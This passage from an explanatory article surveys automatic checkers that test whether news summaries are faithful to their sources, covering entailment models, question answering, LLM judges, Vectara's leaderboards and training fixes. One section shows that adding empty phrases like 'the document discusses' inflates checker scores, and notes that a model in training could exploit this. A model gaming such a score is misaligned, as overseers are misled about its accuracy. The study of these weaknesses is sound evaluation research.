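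*MiniCheck* (2024) attributes the weakness of earlier checkers to their training data, which rarely required a model to check several facts or combine several sentences. Its main example is an interview about airlines. The interviewer says some airlines regard both weather and labour problems as beyond their control. The guest accepts this excuse for weather but not for labour. A summary claims that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The summary is wrong only about weather, and a checker has to combine what the two speakers said to find the error.

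To teach this skill, MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write articles to fit existing claims:

1. A language model splits a claim into single facts, such as "Harlow Foods warned of job losses".
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "Harlow Foods owns the Leeds warehouse" and "The warehouse's owner warned of job losses".
3. GPT-4 writes a passage containing all these sentences, which gives an example of a supported claim.
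4. GPT-4 writes the passage again without one of the sentences, which should leave the claim unsupported.

The last step often failed because the rest of the passage still supported the claim, so the developers discarded 53% of these passages. A second method started from real news articles. GPT-4 summarised part of an article in one sentence, a program deleted sentences from that part one at a time, and GPT-4 decided which facts still had support.

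The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from an existing inference dataset. Three of the developers checked a sample of 80 generated examples and found that about four in five labels were right, slightly below the typical accuracy of a single human annotator. The largest version of MiniCheck reads about 500 words of an article at a time.

To create training examples, FactCC changes the claim, whereas MiniCheck mostly changes the evidence. The same claim can therefore appear in MiniCheck's data both with and without support, so the model can't learn to reject a claim just because its wording looks odd. That is probably why a few thousand such examples helped so much. Changing the evidence also makes the method depend less on guessing which mistakes summarisers will make.

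### From a score to a verdict

A publisher or a leaderboard needs a yes or no, so a checker's score needs a cut-off. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, publishes a checker called HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, which scores each summary between 0 and 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated and the rest count as consistent, so a score of 0.51 gets the same verdict as 0.99. The share of a model's summaries that fail is its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard, which covered more than 130 models when Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) described it in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They disclose that HHEM's training data included RAGTruth, a dataset of model outputs with human labels for hallucinations, but most of the training details are confidential.

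Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to set a separate cut-off for each dataset. *MiniCheck* used the midpoint of the score range for all datasets, because somebody checking a new kind of text may have no labelled examples. It reports that most checkers give scores close to one end of the range or the other, so moving the cut-off slightly makes little difference. SummaC-Conv was an exception and became much less accurate without a cut-off tuned to each dataset.

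### Comparing answers to questions

Question-answering checkers rely on the idea that if a summary is faithful, a question about it should get the same answer from the summary and from the article. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a checker called QAGS, which works in four steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes questions to which they are the answers.
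2. QAGS removes duplicates, very short questions and any question that a second model cannot answer from the summary. It keeps the 20 most probable.
3. The second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article, by copying a phrase from the text. It can also report that the text contains no answer.
4. QAGS measures the word overlap between each pair of answers as an F1 score and averages the results.

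In summary A, "A man has been arrested", the only noun phrase is "a man", so the question would be "Who has been arrested?" and the summary's answer would be "a man". The article doesn't mention an arrest, so the model should report no answer, which would give A a score of zero. But it could easily choose "a 34-year-old man", the only man in the article. If the comparison ignores the word "a", the two answers have an F1 score of 0.67, which is fairly good for an unsupported claim. This can happen because the mistake is in the verb, and the wording of the question already assumes that someone was arrested.

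QAGS works better on names and places. One summary of the 2019 attack near London Bridge called the attacker Faisal Khan and placed the attack in a Cambridge University building. The article gave his name as Usman Khan and the location as Fishmongers' Hall, so two of the questions exposed the errors. QAGS can also raise false alarms. For a story about mummified ibises, the question "Where were the birds found?" produced "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both answers were correct, but they scored zero because they shared no words.

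Wang, Cho and Lewis examined 400 questions about XSum summaries and found that the model's answer from the article was wrong for about a third of them. For 8%, the answer was correct but worded differently. A system tested in *TRUE* (2022) handles differences in wording by using an inference model to help compare the answers. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared different choices for each component and found that writing the questions and deciding whether the article answers them at all were especially important. The second step determines whether the checker catches summary A.

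This approach can also detect omissions if the questions come from the article instead of the summary. "Who are police questioning?" has an answer in the Leeds article but none in summary D. Laban and colleagues note that a checker called QuestEval generates questions from both the article and the summary. But most articles contain many details that a good summary should leave out, so an unanswered question is not necessarily a fault.

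### Checking the grammar

Some checkers test how words relate to each other, which helps them catch errors in verbs. DAE uses a grammatical parser to find pairs of related words in the summary, such as a verb and its object, and tests whether the article supports each relationship. Other programs extract triples of subject, verb and object from both texts and compare them. If the article has "Police are questioning a 34-year-old man" and the summary has "Police have arrested a 34-year-old man", the checker detects the error because (police, question, man) differs from (police, arrest, man).

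Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026) propose a recent version of this method in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*. Their version records negation but has no step for words such as "could", and it skips reporting verbs such as "said". It would therefore lose the caution in the company's warning about jobs, the part summary B got wrong. Their final score also rewards triples that match the reference summary, so it measures more than support from the article.

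### Language models as judges

A large language model can judge a summary without any special training. The prompt contains the article and the summary and asks whether they are consistent, sometimes with an instruction to reason step by step. The model can judge the whole summary at once, or it can first split it into single claims. Take this summary of the Leeds article: "Police are questioning a 34-year-old man after a fire in Leeds, and Harlow Foods is to cut 60 jobs." A model might split it as follows:

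- Police are questioning a man. (supported)
- The man is 34. (supported)
- There was a fire in Leeds. (supported)
- Harlow Foods is to cut 60 jobs. (not supported)

The summary passes only if every claim passes, and an editor can see which claims need changing.

Splitting can lose information, though. The word "after" may suggest that the police are questioning the man about the fire, but none of the four claims includes this connection. A better list would have a fifth claim for it, so that a checker could catch false causal links like those Feng and colleagues noticed.

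Splitting also requires more checks, because a typical sentence contains two to four facts. *MiniCheck* reports that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, and recommends against it unless it brings a clear benefit. Tamber and colleagues found that the strongest language models did better when they judged whole summaries, though the prompts also differed. AlignScore and some other small checkers did better on single claims, possibly because a short claim gives them less to compare at once.

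Another problem is that a sentence may be unclear on its own. A checker given only "Police are questioning them" can't tell who "them" refers to. MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 rewrite such sentences to be self-contained, but this didn't improve accuracy on their benchmark. Showing the judge the whole summary is simpler and cheaper. On two sets of dialogue summaries, asking GPT-4 to judge every sentence at once gave similar accuracy and reduced the cost from $16.70 to $6.72.

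Tamber and colleagues tried to improve on ordinary model judges by giving the judge examples labelled by human annotators. Their method, FaithJudge, takes these from FaithBench, which has ten labelled summaries for each of 75 articles. The prompt includes other summaries of the same article, with each hallucination marked, shown with the relevant part of the article, and labelled unwanted, benign or questionable. For example, if annotators had labelled another summary's claim of an arrest as unwanted because the article mentions only questioning, the judge would have a good reason to reject "Police arrested a 34-year-old man over the Leeds fire".

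To test this, they showed the judge nine labelled summaries of an article and asked it to assess the tenth. With more examples in the prompt, the judge caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms. The best judge they tried, OpenAI's o3-mini, still flagged too few summaries, passing 50 of the 84 that annotators had labelled benign.

FaithJudge's main limitation is that it can check a summary only if people have already labelled several other summaries of the same article. It works well for comparing new models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't check a summary of this morning's news until those labels exist.

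### Cost, location and blind spots

The table compares the main families. The costs are for the roughly 13,000 checks in MiniCheck's test set, at 2024 prices.

| Family | Cost | How precisely it locates an error | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | AlignScore $0.20, MiniCheck $0.24, SummaC $0.85 | Usually a summary sentence; FactCCX highlights words | Wrong links between summary sentences; one bad sentence in a good summary |
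| Question answering | QAFactEval $1.87 | A phrase, with the conflicting answer from the article | Wrong verbs; possibilities stated as facts |
| Language-model judge | GPT-4 $107, or $212 with claim splitting | A single claim, with a written explanation if requested | Plausible additions, especially true ones |

At these prices, a newsroom that checked 1,000 three-sentence summaries a day would pay about $25 for GPT-4 or 5 cents for AlignScore. Most publishers could afford either. The difference matters much more in training, which may require millions of checks. A million would cost about $8,000 with GPT-4 and $15 with AlignScore. Speed also matters in training. On a single graphics processor, Laban and colleagues measured about 13,900 articles a minute for FactCC, 430 for SummaC, and 23 to 34 for two question-answering checkers.

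The small entailment checkers give less help to an editor. MiniCheck returns a score but doesn't show which word caused it, so its developers suggest splitting the sentence into claims to help locate the problem. The simpler version of SummaC is easier to interpret, because its table of scores shows which summary sentence has weak support and which article sentence came closest to supporting it. Small checkers can also miss details. When Wang, Kulkarni and Qi changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a claim about Napoleon's wife, AlignScore's score barely changed.

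Errors that span two summary sentences are difficult for any checker that reads one sentence at a time. Kryściński and colleagues give wrong pronouns and confused time order as examples of errors FactCC can't handle. A judge that reads the whole summary at least has the necessary information. Combining different types of checker can also help, since they make different mistakes. Fabbri and colleagues got better results from combining a question-answering checker with an entailment checker than from using either alone.

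### Which checkers are in use in 2026

Researchers still use several of the older entailment checkers. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) train summarisers with SummaC-Conv and a measure of text similarity, chosen because both need less computation than stronger checkers. They evaluate the results with AlignScore and FactCC to allow comparison with an earlier study. Katwe and colleagues include SummaC as a baseline. Comparability probably explains much of FactCC's continued use, since the artificial mistakes it was trained on imitate those of summarisers from 2019.

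Question-answering checkers are less popular. Ye and colleagues left them out because they take a lot of computing and need a question-writing model trained on suitable data, which didn't exist for one of the study's two datasets. Language-model judges have become common instead. Ye and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare summaries and classify their errors, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou relied on such judges in their study of averaging bias. Vectara added a FaithJudge leaderboard in 2025 and kept its HHEM leaderboard, which can rate a new model without human labels.

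## How far a consistency score can be trusted

If a checker passes 98% of a model's summaries, a publisher can conclude that about 98% of them are faithful only if the checker's verdicts match those of careful readers, its scores depend on a summary's content and not its style, and the test articles resemble the ones the publisher will use. None of these conditions holds completely.

### Agreement with people

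Researchers test a checker on summaries that people have already labelled. If only a few of these are unfaithful, a checker that passes everything will look accurate, so the usual measure gives equal weight to both kinds of summary:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of unfaithful summaries flagged} + \text{share of faithful summaries passed}\right)$$

Passing everything scores 50%, and so does tossing a coin.

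AggreFact (2023) combines several older datasets of labelled summaries, mostly of news, and converts their labels to a common scheme. One part contains summaries by fine-tuned versions of BART, PEGASUS and a similar model, T5. Tamber and colleagues ran the same checkers on that part and on newer summaries, including FaithBench's difficult cases and RAGTruth's summaries, which come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four open models. The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, for checkers that read the whole summary at once.

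| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 52.6 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 81.6 | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.1 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

The best and worst checkers are less than ten points apart on AggreFact but about thirty apart on RAGTruth. HHEM scores 12 points lower on RAGTruth than on AggreFact, even though its training data included other RAGTruth examples. AlignScore falls almost to chance when it checks whole summaries, but reaches 67.9% when it checks one claim at a time, so the longer input explains part of its drop. The larger models' scores fall much less. A small checker's good scores on BART's summaries are therefore weak evidence that it can judge a current model's summaries.

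The FaithBench column needs more caution because the benchmark was built from hard cases. Five detectors, including HHEM and two GPT judges, classified summaries from Vectara's leaderboard. Bao and colleagues then chose articles for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Some of the passages were designed to mislead, such as one that mixed facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. In the first version of the benchmark, twelve detectors had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%. The selection lowers scores, since at least one detector must be wrong whenever they disagree. But three versions of MiniCheck, which took no part in the selection, also scored only 50% to 55%. Checkers should do better on an ordinary day's summaries.

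FaithJudge, which shows a judge human-labelled summaries of the same article, did much better. With o3-mini as the judge it reached 84%, flagging 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and passing 176 of the 203 consistent ones. A majority vote among several judges scored slightly lower, at 80% to 81%. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from labelling errors, which Tamber and colleagues noticed in FaithBench.

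Even 84% can give a misleading hallucination rate. FaithJudge caught 81% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 13% of consistent ones. If it made errors at the same rates on another set of summaries, of which a share $r$ was unfaithful, it would report

$$\text{reported rate} = 0.81\,r + 0.13\,(1-r)$$

If the true rate were 5%, the reported rate would be about 16%, and three in four flagged summaries would be faithful. Ordinary summaries are easier to judge, so the real distortion is probably smaller. But false alarms matter more as summarisers improve, because there are more faithful summaries to flag by mistake.

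HHEM has the opposite problem and flags too few unfaithful summaries. Tamber and colleagues report that it had a balanced accuracy of 52.6% on FaithBench and an F1 score, averaged over the two verdicts, of 32.9%. Given the numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries, these scores imply that HHEM flagged fewer than one in ten of the unfaithful ones. HHEM was used to help select the articles, which puts it at a disadvantage on this test. Still, a checker that misses most hard-to-detect errors will report a low hallucination rate for a model that makes mostly errors of that kind.

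A biased checker could still rank models correctly if it made the same errors for all of them. Ten models form 45 pairs. When all kinds of hallucination were counted, Vectara's HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 of these pairs differently from the human labels, and FaithJudge ordered six differently. A random ranking would reverse about 22 on average. HHEM's ranking came from the leaderboard's full set of articles, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it. Bao and colleagues had earlier used a smaller version of FaithBench and found that the leaderboard generally agreed with the human labels. Both papers come largely from Vectara, so their criticism of the company's own checker is more credible than praise would have been.

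### What raises a score

A checker's scores can match human judgments for the wrong reasons. If faithful summaries tend to share more words with their articles, for example, a checker could do fairly well just by measuring that overlap. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) looks for such shortcuts in six checkers. They are QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (another model trained for the task) and GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to act as a judge.

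One study trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap, then used its predictions to sort a separate set of summaries. A summary was easy if the network was confident and right, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium otherwise. All six checkers did substantially worse on hard summaries than on easy ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply, while the other four held up better on medium summaries.

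This suggests that checkers rely partly on surface features, but wrong labels may explain some of the drop. If an annotator mislabels a summary and the network gets it right, the summary counts as a confident mistake and is put in the hard group. An accurate checker will also appear to be wrong on that summary. Wrong labels like those Seo and colleagues found in fact-checking benchmarks are common enough to matter here.

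Ramprasad and Wallace's next experiment used pairs of summaries from GenAudit, a dataset in which people had corrected unfaithful summaries with as few changes as possible. They also asked GPT-4 to paraphrase, simplify and reword summaries without changing their meaning. A good checker should give the corrected version a higher score and ignore the rewording. Corrections did not meaningfully raise the scores from QuestEval or SummaC-Conv. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a lower score when a rewrite introduced a negative, even if the meaning stayed the same. In one rewrite, an author who mistakenly believed that a test was on a certain day became an author who did not realise that it was not on that day. GPT-4 may have accidentally changed the meaning of a few summaries, though Ramprasad and Wallace believe this was rare.

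Adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary also raised its score with most of the checkers, often by at least as much as a real correction did. QuestEval and the GPT judge were the exceptions. A checker that averages over sentences is bound to give a higher score, because the copied sentence scores close to 1 and raises the average while the false one stays in the summary.

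When summarizing news, some models copy more from the article than others. If two models make the same number of errors, the one that includes more copied sentences can get a higher average consistency score. The extra sentences can also lift a summary that contains an error over the cut-off, which lowers a hallucination rate based on whole summaries.

Finally, Ramprasad and Wallace tried to raise scores with words that carry no information. They looked for two-word sequences that were unusually common in the top fifth of summaries by each checker's scores. These included "the document" and "document discusses", so they used the fragment "the document discusses" as one test phrase. The other was a full sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

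The phrases alone scored more than 0.2 higher than real summaries with SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, on scales from 0 to 1. Adding them to the end of real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error. This gain was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. In examples that Ramprasad and Wallace chose for their effect, AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76, and MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PlayStation claim would now pass and the water claim would only just fail.

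Phrases like "the document discusses" are a greater concern when the consistency score is a target, because a developer, or a model in training, may then use them to raise it. When people use a checker only to test summaries that nobody has tailored to it, there is some force to the objection that no newspaper would publish a summary ending in such a phrase, and that a checker can't be expected to handle text so unlike its training examples. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers offer these checkers for any pair of document and summary.

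### Judges that already know the facts

The GPT judge performed best in these experiments. It consistently gave corrected summaries higher scores, and its scores changed little when GPT-4 reworded a summary and hardly at all in response to the added phrases. However, it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source.

To measure this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia, each paired with a false version and a document rewritten to support it. The judge scored both versions of a claim against an accurate document and against a rewritten one. With an accurate document, it scored the unsupported claim higher only 0.2% of the time. This rose to 3.1% with a rewritten document, which contradicted the judge's knowledge because the unsupported claim was the true one. The gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also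 narrowed.

News often contradicts what a model learned in training because the world has since changed. If an article names a new president of the European Commission and a summary gives the title to Jean-Claude Juncker, a judge trained on older text may rate the summary as consistent. A judge may also give a high score to a summary that silently corrects an error in the article. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and stronger judges may follow the source more closely.

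True additions are a more common problem. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes a test of 50 pairs of summaries. In each pair, the models DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 summarised the same article. R1 often added true details, such as "cannabis" in a story where police had found "plants" in a grow house. Five people labelled the summaries, and Vectara compared their labels with the results from HHEM and from a language-model judge given different prompts.

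| Checker | Agreement with people on R1's summaries | Agreement on V3's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 88% | 70% |
| Judge, simple prompt | 14% | 63% |
| Judge, told to reason step by step | 17% | 67% |
| Judge, told to analyse each sentence | 78% | 62% |

The judge accepted most of the true additions unless its prompt told it to check the summary sentence by sentence. FaithJudge also tends to accept them. A simple prompt is therefore not enough for an editor who wants to know about every addition.

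The table doesn't support Vectara's case for using HHEM instead of a judge. The test included only pairs for which HHEM had flagged one summary and passed the other. People found hallucinations in 46 of R1's 50 summaries, so a program that flagged every summary would have agreed with people 92% of the time, compared with 88% for HHEM. For V3, a program that passed every summary would have agreed with people 62% of the time, compared with 70% for HHEM. HHEM probably does detect additions that judges accept, but the 88% figure greatly overstates how well it tells good summaries from bad.

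### A change of test articles

Scores also depend on what the models summarise. Vectara's original leaderboard used about 1,000 texts from sources such as the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and Wikipedia. Many were much shorter than an ordinary news story. Tamber and colleagues report a median length of 217 words, and a quarter of the texts had 42 words or fewer. One consisted of two sentences about a South Korean television show and its hosts.

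By 12 August 2025, the best models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates of 0.6% to 0.8%, a difference of two summaries on 1,000 texts. Their scores had become too close to tell the models apart, and Vectara introduced a new test in November 2025.

| | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | About 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | Median of 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens |
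| Material | News, Wikipedia and texts from earlier research datasets | Ten subjects, including politics, sport, law, medicine and finance |
| Checker | Open version of HHEM | Commercial version of HHEM |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 0.6% | 3.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate on the new test. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the change of test shows that a hallucination rate means little without a description of the articles being summarized.

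Vectara attributes the higher rates to longer, harder texts. That is probably the main reason, but Vectara also changed the prompt and used a different version of the checker. The new prompt tells models to use only the passage, avoid inference and keep the summary to no more than a fifth of the passage's length. Because all of these changed at once, nobody can tell from the two leaderboards how much of the increase came from the texts.

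Within the new test, hallucination rates were generally higher for longer texts. Models may be less accurate about details in long documents, but longer texts also allow longer summaries, which have more chances to contain an error. A 400-word story allows a summary of up to 80 words, while a 10,000-word report allows up to 2,000, and a summary counts as hallucinated whether it contains one error or ten. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of an error, about 3% of three-sentence summaries would contain at least one, compared with 18% of twenty-sentence summaries. Longer texts may also be harder for HHEM to check, and Vectara's announcement gives no separate accuracy figures for them.

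Subject matter and difficulty also affect the rates. Vectara classes about half of the texts as high complexity, and these produced consistently higher rates than the rest. It gives a personal article about panic attacks as an example of a simple text. Its complex example is a technical manual explaining which pins on a processor control how it starts up, which few newsrooms would need to summarize.

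Refusals can also lower a model's hallucination rate, because the leaderboard counts only the texts the model summarises. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 100 out of 1,000 texts. If it refuses 50 of the hardest, including 40 on which it would have hallucinated, its rate falls from 10% to 6.3% even though its summaries are no better. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate for this reason, and its list of the 25 best models leaves out any that answered less than 95% of the time, a limit that the model in this example would still meet.

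Neither version of the leaderboard gives a usable error rate for a publisher that summarises 600-word news stories. The texts in the original test were often too short, and the checker probably missed many subtle errors. The new test includes much longer and more technical material, so its rates may be too high for ordinary news. A breakdown by subject and length is more useful than the overall ranking. A test on the publisher's own stories, with people checking a sample of the verdicts, would be even better.

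Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and recommends both at the end of its announcement. The new articles are private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts. For these reasons, the leaderboard should not be a publisher's only evidence, though its figures may still be right and Vectara's researchers have been open about the weaknesses of HHEM.

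### Why reasoning models did badly

Several of the models above 10% are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They are usually better at difficult tasks, so their poor results need explaining. Vectara had already noticed the pattern on its original test:

| Ordinary model | Rate | Related reasoning model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
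| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |

The differences for DeepSeek and Qwen are large, but those for OpenAI and Google are about nine and five summaries in a thousand and could be due to chance.

Vectara's tests suggest that reasoning does not in itself introduce errors into summaries. When Vectara gave V3 the written reasoning from R1 to help it summarise the article, V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

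Vectara's Ofer Mendelevitch instead blamed the fine-tuning that turns an existing model into a reasoning model, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*. This fits the experiment, since V3 lacked R1's extra training. But the experiment doesn't show what in that training caused the problem, and Vectara calls its explanation a hypothesis.

*The Reasoning Trap* presents evidence that reasoning is at least partly to blame. It studies a different kind of hallucination, in which a model has no suitable tool for a task, such as a search function or calculator, and uses one anyway. Strengthening a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning made this more common, even when the training consisted of unrelated tasks such as mathematics. Switching a model from direct answers to step-by-step thinking, without further training, also made it more common. That last result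 conflicts with the improvement in V3's summaries, but both could be right, because inventing a tool is quite different from adding a fact to a news summary.

Part of the difference may also come from the definition of hallucination. In the 50 pairs that people labelled, 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's contained hallucinations. But 33 of R1's were benign, compared with 7 of V3's, which leaves 13 for R1 and 12 for V3. Vectara calls R1's habit of benign hallucination "overhelping". It warns that its choice of pairs may have inflated the benign share, and 50 pairs are too few to be sure.

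The additions still break the model's instructions if the prompt tells it to use only the passage, and a publisher might have good reasons to forbid them. But "South Korean" in a summary about a South Korean programme is much less likely to mislead a reader than an invented arrest. HHEM flags both in the same way, so Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% could be mostly harmless background or mostly serious errors. Someone would have to sort its flagged summaries by hand to find out, as Vectara did for R1.

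## Errors learned from news datasets, and training that avoids them

Some of the errors that checkers look for come from the training data. When reference summaries contain claims their articles don't support, a model fine-tuned on them learns to make unsupported claims too. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers working mostly with BART and PEGASUS tried to remove this reference noise or make training ignore it. Few people now need those methods for a general-purpose summariser, because they can prompt a large model instead. But the problem returns whenever a publisher fine-tunes a model on its own archive, and a 2025 study has applied similar ideas to newer models.

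### Details missing from the article

Reporters often give a person's full name, age or home town only in the opening sentence. XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the input, so the input often lacks these details. In one example, the input calls a rugby player "Lam, 28" and reports that he has re-signed for Bristol. The reference adds that his first name is Jack, he is a flanker, the club plays in the Championship and the contract lasts until 2018. The reporter presumably knew all this, but a model can't get it from the input.

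Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark hallucinations in 500 XSum references and in four models' summaries of the same articles. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked the same word.

| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum references | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Four models' summaries | 16.9–19.9% | 63.3–71.5% | 73.1–79.3% |

The models' summaries contained hallucinations about as often as the reference summaries did. The reporters' additions were presumably true, but most of the models' additions were false. The models had learned to add details but lacked the knowledge needed to make them accurate. They also made intrinsic errors at least twice as often as the reporters, so cleaner data would probably not have eliminated all their errors.

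Other news datasets have the same problem to varying degrees. For *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a headline-writing dataset, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source text. One headline dates a Microsoft release to Thursday, although the source names no day. *mFACE* (2022) used an entailment checker on XL-Sum, a news dataset in 45 languages. In all but three languages, the checker found that fewer than half of the reference summaries followed from their articles. The share ranged from 28% in Punjabi to 69% in Japanese, though the checker may simply work better in some languages than others.

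CNN/DailyMail is cleaner. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, report errors in only 14% of a sample of summaries by models trained on it. Most came from compressing or merging sentences. But readers in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave the CNN/DailyMail references only 0.84 for faithfulness, less than they gave summaries by two models fine-tuned on that dataset. The references also scored lower for coherence, probably because they are bullet points joined together. One reference, about an expensive handbag, doesn't name the brand until its last sentence.

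### Why the loss rewards additions

Suppose that 30% of the references for reports on player transfers add a first name that the article lacks, and that nothing in the article indicates which references do so. Let $q$ be the probability that the model adds a first name. Ignoring for now which name it chooses, the average loss on this decision is

$$L(q) = -0.3\ln q - 0.7\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of the loss is $-0.3/q + 0.7/(1-q)$, which is zero when $q = 0.3$. The loss is therefore lowest, at 0.61, when the model adds a name exactly as often as the references do. A more faithful model that added a name only 1% of the time would have a loss of 1.39, and one that never added a name would have an infinite loss. More training data of the same kind would only make the model's estimate of the 30% more accurate.

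Whether the model then adds a name depends on the decoding procedure. Sampling would add a name to about 30% of summaries, while greedy decoding would never add one in this simple case. But if 60% of the references added a name, greedy decoding would add one every time. With no evidence in the article, the model would pick the most probable name, so a fluent summary can contain a plausible but wrong first name.

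### When the errors appear

In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved copies of BART and PEGASUS at ten points during fine-tuning. They had each copy summarise 800 articles and used a checker to estimate how many of the summary sentences contained errors. They expected errors to fall as training went on.

On XSum the errors rose instead. Both models began by copying heavily from the article. BART became as abstractive as the references after a tenth of its training and stayed at that level, but its errors kept increasing. So the later errors came from learning particular details in the references, not from a general increase in rewording. In one reference about a security alert, the model soon gave a high probability to "package", which the article supports, but learned the unsupported word "Party" only later and with less confidence.

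*FactPEGASUS* (2022) similarly reports that, for a smaller version of BART, the share of sentences with errors rose by 8 percentage points during fine-tuning.

Stopping training early might therefore avoid some errors, but it can also lower the ROUGE score. BART's ROUGE-1 on XSum rose from 41.9 after a tenth of the training to 44.7 at the end. Part of that gain may not reflect better summaries, since an unsupported detail guessed by the model also raises the score if it happens to be in the reference. A developer who picks the version with the highest ROUGE score could easily pick one that hallucinates more.

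### Dropping noisy pairs

The simplest remedy is to delete bad examples before training. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) found that filtering the training data reduced the number of names that appear in a summary but not in its source. A filter of this kind drops an article-summary pair if the reference summary contains a name that the article lacks, so it would remove Jack Lam's article.

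Later work supports this. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) kept only article-summary pairs in which every name in the reference summary also appeared in the article. On test articles whose references met the same condition, the overlap between names in the model's summaries and in the references rose from 63.0 to 66.0, with little loss of ROUGE. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) found that models were more consistent about names on filtered datasets than on the originals, especially on XSum.

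A name filter misses other kinds of noise. "Harlow Foods is to cut 60 jobs" would pass, because the Leeds article contains both the company's name and the number. An entailment checker might catch the error, but would discard far more data. In *mFACE*, such a filter reduced the Scottish Gaelic examples from 1,313 to 557. Deleting a pair also discards the correct parts of its summary.

Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, tested a BART model that they describe as trained only on XSum pairs without detected errors. Its ROUGE-L was 30.4, compared with 37.1 for ordinary training. Some drop is expected when the test references contain the kinds of details that the filter removes. But the model also scored slightly lower on two factuality checkers, QuestEval and FactCC, so the filtering had no visible benefit here.

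### Masking unsupported words

Goyal and Durrett kept every article-summary pair and ignored only the summary words that the article didn't support. They used a checker called DAE to find these words. Versions of DAE trained on artificial errors were barely better than chance on XSum summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 51% to 54%. A version trained on 2,000 of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked word by word reached 79%.

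They ran this version over the XSum training references and changed the loss to

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} M_t \log P(w_t^* \mid w_1^*,\dots,w_{t-1}^*,\text{article})$$

where $M_t$ is 0 if the checker considers word $t$ unsupported and 1 otherwise. In the rugby example, "Jack" would get a 0. The model would still read the word as part of the context for "Lam", but would no longer lower its loss by predicting it.

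They then trained BART on 50,000 pairs in three ways, starting from a version already trained on XSum. The table includes Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation method.

| Training | Words with errors | Sentences with errors | Human score for factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1 |
| Masking | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5 |

The first two columns overstate the benefit of masking, because DAE was used both to choose the words to mask and to count the errors afterwards. The human scores are better evidence, though they cover only 50 articles. Seven people judged each summary, and masking improved the average score by 9 points, but most of their verdicts were unfavourable even with masking.

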